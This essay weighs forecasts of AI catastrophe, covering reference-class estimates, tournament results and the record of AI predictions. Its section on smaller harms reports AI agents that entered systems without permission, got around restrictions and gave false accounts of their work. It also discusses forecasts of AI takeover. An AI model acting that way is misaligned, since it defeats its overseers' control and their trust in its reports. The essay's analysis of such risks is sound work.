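Failed prophecies cannot supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an estimate has to start from some other set of past cases. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several such sets for "superhuman AGI", meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. The resulting estimates of the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

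The table shows the main estimates for a fifty-year period. Each average gives more weight to the figures that Freitas-Groff found more credible.

| Reference class | What the estimate measures | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed extinction threats | Chance that asteroids, exploding stars, bioterrorism and so on kill everyone | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| AI accidents so far | Chance of an accident that kills 8 billion people, projected from the small ones | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
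| Product defects | Share of cars, drugs and meat with serious faults | Near 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that the next one causes extinction, given that earlier ones did not | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that die out when one appears | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

Someone who thinks AI resembles an asteroid will start with a risk estimate more than a thousand times lower than someone who thinks it resembles humans arriving among the mammoths. Neither comparison is absurd. People who argue that AI is dangerous often point out that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, so it seems fair to check how other animals fared. But humans killed many of those animals by hunting them, and the animals, unlike people building AI, had no part in designing the species that threatened them.

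Even within the species comparison, the estimate depends heavily on which species count as relevant newcomers. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached their part of the world, so counting only humans gives 50%. Averaging over all eight species of great ape gives about 6%, because the other seven have not wiped out any species. Averaging over some 450 species of primates gives 0.1%.

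The method of averaging matters nearly as much. Freitas-Groff's ordinary average over all the classes is 3.8%, but the geometric mean of the same figures is 0.03%, less than a hundredth as large. The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so it gives very small estimates more influence.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of the resources now available to people that such an AI would control. These estimates run from 5% to 60%, far higher than those for extinction. They rest on comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of national spending that passes through governments. Citizens give governments a lot of money without losing control of them, so the estimates describe how much power AI might have more than how likely it is to do harm.

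Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough. The range of results is too wide to guide a decision about precautions, but it counts against both confidence that AI will cause extinction and dismissal of the risk. Few of the classes make extinction more likely than not, and several make it too likely to ignore.

### Counting harmless inventions

The class of threatening inventions most closely matches the skeptics' argument, because it consists of technologies that did not kill everyone, though a reasonable person might once have feared they would. The calculation also shows how much a long run of harmless outcomes can prove.

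Let n be the number of such inventions, all of them harmless so far. The plain failure rate, 0 out of n, would imply that the next invention is perfectly safe, which nobody should conclude from a handful of cases. Freitas-Groff therefore begins with a standard assumption for an unknown probability, called the Jeffreys prior. In effect, it adds half an extinction and half a harmless invention to the record before counting anything. After n harmless inventions, the record contains 0.5 extinctions out of n + 1 inventions, so the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

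0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

This gives 50% with no inventions, 5% with nine, and 0.5% with 99. Readers can work backward from each published percentage to the number of inventions behind it.

| How Freitas-Groff counted threatening inventions | Implied n | 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) | Risk per invention that the record nearly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invention separately | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Only distinct kinds of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
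| From the share of today's new technologies that look threatening | 6.9 | 6.33% | 49% |

The last count is not a whole number because it comes from a proportion rather than a list. As a check, the final column shows the risk r at which n harmless inventions in a row would have only a 1% chance, so that (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.01. The values of n calculated from the estimates reproduce the figures Freitas-Groff published for this limit.

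The final column also shows that a short record proves little. Seven harmless inventions are strong evidence only against a risk above about one in two for each. Even 81 would be compatible with a risk of a few percent each, and it is hard to name that many inventions that sensible people thought might end humanity.

The estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Someone who began at 1% instead of 50%, and gave that assumption the same weight, would use 0.01 ÷ (n + 1) and get results 50 times lower, between 0.01% and 0.13%. The results would stay 50 times lower no matter how many harmless inventions were counted. Freitas-Groff accepts that the published figures are probably too high for this reason and suggests treating them as an upper bound. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because nobody could have counted an invention that killed everyone. Someone who thought survival was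 no evidence at all would have to stay at the initial 50% forever, which is a good reason to doubt that starting point.

If we grant every premise of the skeptics' argument, we can use the same formula to estimate roughly how likely the next prediction of catastrophe is to be true. Suppose people had made 50 independent predictions of the end of civilization, all of them false. The chance that the next one is true would then be about 1%, or about 0.1% after 500 false predictions. Those probabilities are low for most purposes, but a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

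### Whether any reference class will do

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), Princeton computer scientists who doubt many claims about AI, argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class because no past event is similar enough. Car insurers can use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. Political events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, they think we can't learn from the extinction of mammoths or the Industrial Revolution whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

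They consider two other ways to justify a probability: a reliable theory and the forecaster's record on other questions. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a much larger one should strike, but nobody has such a theory for AI. To test the value of a forecaster's record, they imagine a perfect forecaster and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. On the squared-error score used for Russell's forecast of nuclear war, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

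Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to restrict people, for example by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, when nobody can justify the numbers to the public. They don't object to the forecasts as research, or to companies using them.

The objection is strong against precise figures, and Freitas-Groff's thousandfold range supports it. But it applies equally to the argument from failed predictions. Anyone who infers from Ehrlich and Morgenthau that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe is also using a reference class, and a looser one than most. The past can't justify an estimate of one in a million if it can't justify one of 10%.

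Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". Freitas-Groff replies to such objections that some reference classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows what one has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. A government that does nothing about AI because the risk is speculative is acting as if the risk were too low to justify precautions, even if it never makes an estimate.

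In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) objects to using a reference class to end an argument. He was answering a writer on the same forum who had put the belief in self-improving AI in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". That writer counted such beliefs as having come true 0% of the time and concluded that there was no need to examine the details.

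Yudkowsky agrees that ignoring the details can work well. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they usually finished, the students said one day before. Their past record was a better guide than their plans because each new essay was much like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's test for relying on the past record is whether the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble one another.

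Where that test fails, each side can choose the reference class that suits it, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster, and projected that the economy would eventually double every week or two. Yudkowsky would compare AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. A reader of *Memetic Judo #1* compared AI with new machines, which usually break the first time they run at full power, and doubted that an AI could conquer the world without a fatal software fault.

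In a reply that is evidently his, Hanson denies trying to end the conversation. He thinks everyone, including Yudkowsky, reasons with general categories, and that the useful question is how well each category has worked before. By his reasoning, people who rely on "intelligence" and "self-improving" should check how well others have predicted with those ideas. Another reader added that it isn't rude to expect a certain kind of argument to be weak, as long as one still listens to it.

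In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing list exchange, one participant suggested collecting every case in which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it, then checking how many of the events happened and how long they took. Another replied that if a reference class isn't obvious, one can't simply make one up. The count would still be useful for judging how much to trust people who say that history is no guide, though, like any other count of warnings, it would miss forgotten predictions.

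By Yudkowsky's test, the failed prophecies are a poor reference class for judging AI itself. Ehrlich's famines, Toynbee's larger wars and Camping's Judgment Day would have had unrelated causes. They are alike only in that someone was sure each would happen and was wrong, so they are better evidence about forecasters than about technology.

As evidence about forecasters, the failed predictions count against Yudkowsky too. In 2010 he wanted to use reasoning about causes only "to make weak, vague predictions", but in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a strong, specific prediction. Ehrlich also reasoned from causes, and his account of population and food seemed convincing to many educated people until the harvests showed it was wrong. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of an unprecedented disaster,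 but a much weaker reason to dismiss Hubinger's 10% estimate.

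## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

People who warn about AI have been somewhat better than those who dismiss the warnings at predicting how fast AI would improve. The largest study of whether this makes them better at predicting a catastrophe found no sign that it does.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest studied biological, nuclear, climate or general long-term risks. Participants answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about the rest of the century. They also spent months exchanging arguments, because the organizers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other.

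*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with 4% for nuclear weapons. They put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

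In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suspect that people look mainly for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

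There are reasons for caution about both figures. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so the experts were probably more worried than their profession as a whole. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Practiced forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but estimates below 1% may still depend a lot on the format. Other forecasters with good records also disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety, a group of 13, gave a 25% chance that AI would escape human control and take over by 2100, although that is a different question from extinction.

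The organizers could not pay people in 2100 for being right, so they partly rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anyone would work hard to choose between such low probabilities for a little extra money or credibility. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would reveal little about which group forecast better. A reader who trusts the two groups equally today should then lower the experts' share of that trust only from 50% to 49.3%.

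### Who was right by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results, including the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
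| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI progress should have shifted to about 79% trust in the experts. The other three results also favor the experts, but they add less evidence than three independent results would, because all four depend on whether AI in general improved faster than expected. The experts may also have done better because they knew the field, not because they worried about it.

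The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' overestimate was about twice as large. Expecting less change than the experts did made the superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

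Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

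The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with that person's estimates of long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, so a skeptic cannot cite their 0.38% as the estimate of the better forecasters. The four AI results support Bregman's claim that the most alarmed people have the better record, but the tournament as a whole does not.

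The result does not show that 3% and 0.38% are equally good estimates, or that forecasting skill is useless beyond a few years. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, and with 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. If the more accurate forecasters really were less worried, with a correlation of 0.2, and half the variation in accuracy scores was luck, the measured correlation would be about 0.14, which the researchers could not have distinguished from zero.

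A larger sample might not settle the matter either, because people who disagree about 2100 often agree about the next few years. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants made unremarkable short-range forecasts. If two people predict the same thing for 2025, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100. Similarly, the two kinds of scenario in *The Limits to Growth* looked much alike until about 2020.

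### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have since raised their expectations, and AI has mostly continued to exceed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that answers questions about AI every month. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, while the experts gave 9%.

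The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is at level 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These questions are about AI's power and importance, so the two groups' growing agreement on them does not mean they agree about extinction.

AI nearly reached the level in one of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported 3.1 hours on May 8.

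In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the prize problems. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

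Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts from another survey, this one mostly of people who worry about AI. At the turn of 2024 and 2025, 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, made predictions for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

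| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard math problems solved (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real programming faults fixed (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking-contest tasks solved (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
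| OpenAI raises its rating of its models' hacking risk to medium | 60% chance | It did |
| OpenAI raises its rating of their biological and chemical weapons risk to high | 30% chance | It did |

The forecasters were close on two of the three tests and too low on the third, and they did not overestimate the dangers OpenAI would report. They most overestimated how many other people would come to share their concern. But they forecast only a year ahead, so it would be unfair to compare them with the tournament's superforecasters, who forecast nearly three years ahead. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

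### Have any warnings of AI catastrophe failed?

In December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that people who warn about AI had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe had followed. A writer who also worries about AI then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified.

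The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers agreed with the writer. The standard was also strict, since it excluded proposals for regulation. The replies included several embarrassing cases. In 2023 the Future Society, a research group, put AI models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. Models above the lower limit were already in public use, and none has caused a catastrophe. This is not strictly a false alarm, because the group was proposing rules rather than predicting a disaster, but it suggests that the group overrated the danger of such models.

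In an often-cited case from February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had never suggested that GPT-2 might end the world, so this was not a failed doomsday prediction. The warning was too cautious about GPT-2 but early about the technology, because people now use more capable models for all three purposes.

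At least one prediction with a date has failed, although it concerned a different technology. In 1999, when he was about 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. He has since avoided giving dates for AI. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. His forecast is still open, because that period ends in 2043.

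Few prominent people seem to have predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has now passed. This is little evidence of their accuracy, because few of those who have warned of catastrophe gave a date, and a warning without one can't be proved wrong. In the terms used for Finley's tornado forecasts, the record has no hits and almost no false alarms, which leaves no basis for calculating the precision of such warnings. The writer who searched for failed predictions did offer a deadline, saying that critics may fairly accuse the movement of crying wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

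The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group of forecasters, is much easier to check. It describes how AI might automate its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, kill almost everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They judged most of their other predictions for 2025 to be on track. However, they had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead, and the real lead was 2 months at most. They may also have been too optimistic in predicting that AI products would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", though the case is arguable because users had partly provoked it.

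Other public scorecards are mixed. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, four that nobody can judge yet, and one wrong, which was that freely available models would fade. All of these forecasts are mainly about technology and business, and the people who made them chose what to predict.

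### What smaller harms can show

Several lesser warnings have come true. Security researchers said AI would make hacking faster and cheaper, and by late 2026 attackers were regularly breaking into computer networks with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Safety researchers said such agents would sometimes pursue a goal in ways their users had not allowed. Companies have since reported agents that entered systems without permission, got around restrictions or gave false accounts of what they had done.

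These successes should raise the estimated risk of a catastrophe, but only modestly. Suppose someone began with three views of the future, and rapid progress in AI was less likely under the first than under the other two.

| View | Confidence before | Chance of the rapid progress seen, on this view | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress soon stalls | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| AI becomes very powerful and people keep control | 45% | 50% | 75% |
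| AI becomes very powerful and causes a catastrophe | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The progress is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall. But it would be expected under both the second and third views, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. Even if a stall were ruled out, the chance of catastrophe would rise only to 10%.

Misbehaving agents are somewhat better evidence, since they bear on whether people can keep control. But new technologies usually have accidents, so we would expect some misbehavior even if engineers were going to fix the problem in time. If such incidents are one and a half times as likely on the third view as on the second, the odds favoring the second view fall from 9:1 to 6:1. The trend in serious misbehavior as systems grow more capable would be more informative, because the two views imply different trends.

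The same caution applies to skeptics' mistakes. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict how far AI would get in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about mathematics, but he could still be right that AI will not kill everyone. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that nobody has convincingly explained how even a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to take over to killing every last person. That argument does not depend on how good AI is at proving theorems. Denrell and Fang's work on bold forecasts is another reason not to treat one striking success, by either side, as proof of good judgment in general.

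### Are they forecasts or plans?

Recht, who teaches a course on forecasting, has a different objection to giving forecasters credit for predicting AI progress. He argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* repeat what engineers, executives and investors say they want to build, and that some of it comes true because the companies then receive trillions of dollars to build it. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes, and he thinks the desires behind them should frighten people.

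Recht is right that someone can predict a company's next product by listening to its staff, without understanding anything about the dangers. This is another reason why correct forecasts of AI progress are weak evidence about catastrophe. But a well-funded plan is also good evidence of what will happen. Todd found that people who believed company leaders, and allowed for some delay, would have predicted progress better than most experts did.

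Money does not make every plan succeed, either. Hydrogen and carbon removal also had investors, engineers and ambitious targets, but in 2024 both were far behind what the tournament's participants had expected. Judging which plans will work still requires forecasting.

The objection that forecasts copy companies' plans is weakest for forecasts of catastrophe, which matter most. Companies intend to build very capable AI, but the feared catastrophe is mostly an accident, in which the AI does something its makers did not want. Recht anticipates this reply and says technologists want to see a "machine god" rule the Earth, whether it kills people or keeps them as pets. A few may want that, but no company planned for its agents to break into other people's systems or to lie about it.

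### Forecasts that are still open

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Several people responded with unusually near-term forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

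Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their dates a lot. They moved them later during 2025, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his estimate of when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than the rest of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's model at the time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they infer from METR's report. They deserve credit for publishing each change and admitting that the acceleration surprised them, but a forecast that has moved by about a year in three months may well move again.

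In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The table lists the main forecasts from 2026, including those of Shlegeris and Hubinger, and when each can be checked.

| Forecast | When to check it |
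|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks of about 3.4 hours (median expert on the panel) | End of 2026 |
| AI may take over within 6 to 12 months (Christiano) | November 2027 |
| Perhaps a 20% chance that AI has made normal life impossible (Shlegeris) | November 2027 |
| A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | End of 2027 |
| 35 to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | End of 2027 |
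| It would be surprising if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed (Mowshowitz) | End of 2028 |
| AI will not have killed everyone (Marcus) | 2030 |
| More than a 10% chance that AI has killed everyone (Hubinger) | September 2036 |

The next batch of the tournament's questions also comes due in 2030. If Marcus is wrong, nobody will be left to score him.

Forecasts about what AI can do will face a much harder test than forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a reader equally trusts Shlegeris and a skeptic who puts the same risk at 1%. After a normal year, the reader's trust in Shlegeris should fall only from 50% to 45%. Suppose the reader also equally trusts a forecaster who gives a 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 and a skeptic who gives 5%. If 2028 arrives without such AI, trust in the forecaster who said 65% should fall from 50% to 27%.

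When Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much, though they urged companies and governments to do so. If no such AI exists by the end of 2027, anyone judging the forecast will first have to decide whether someone deliberately slowed development enough to void it.
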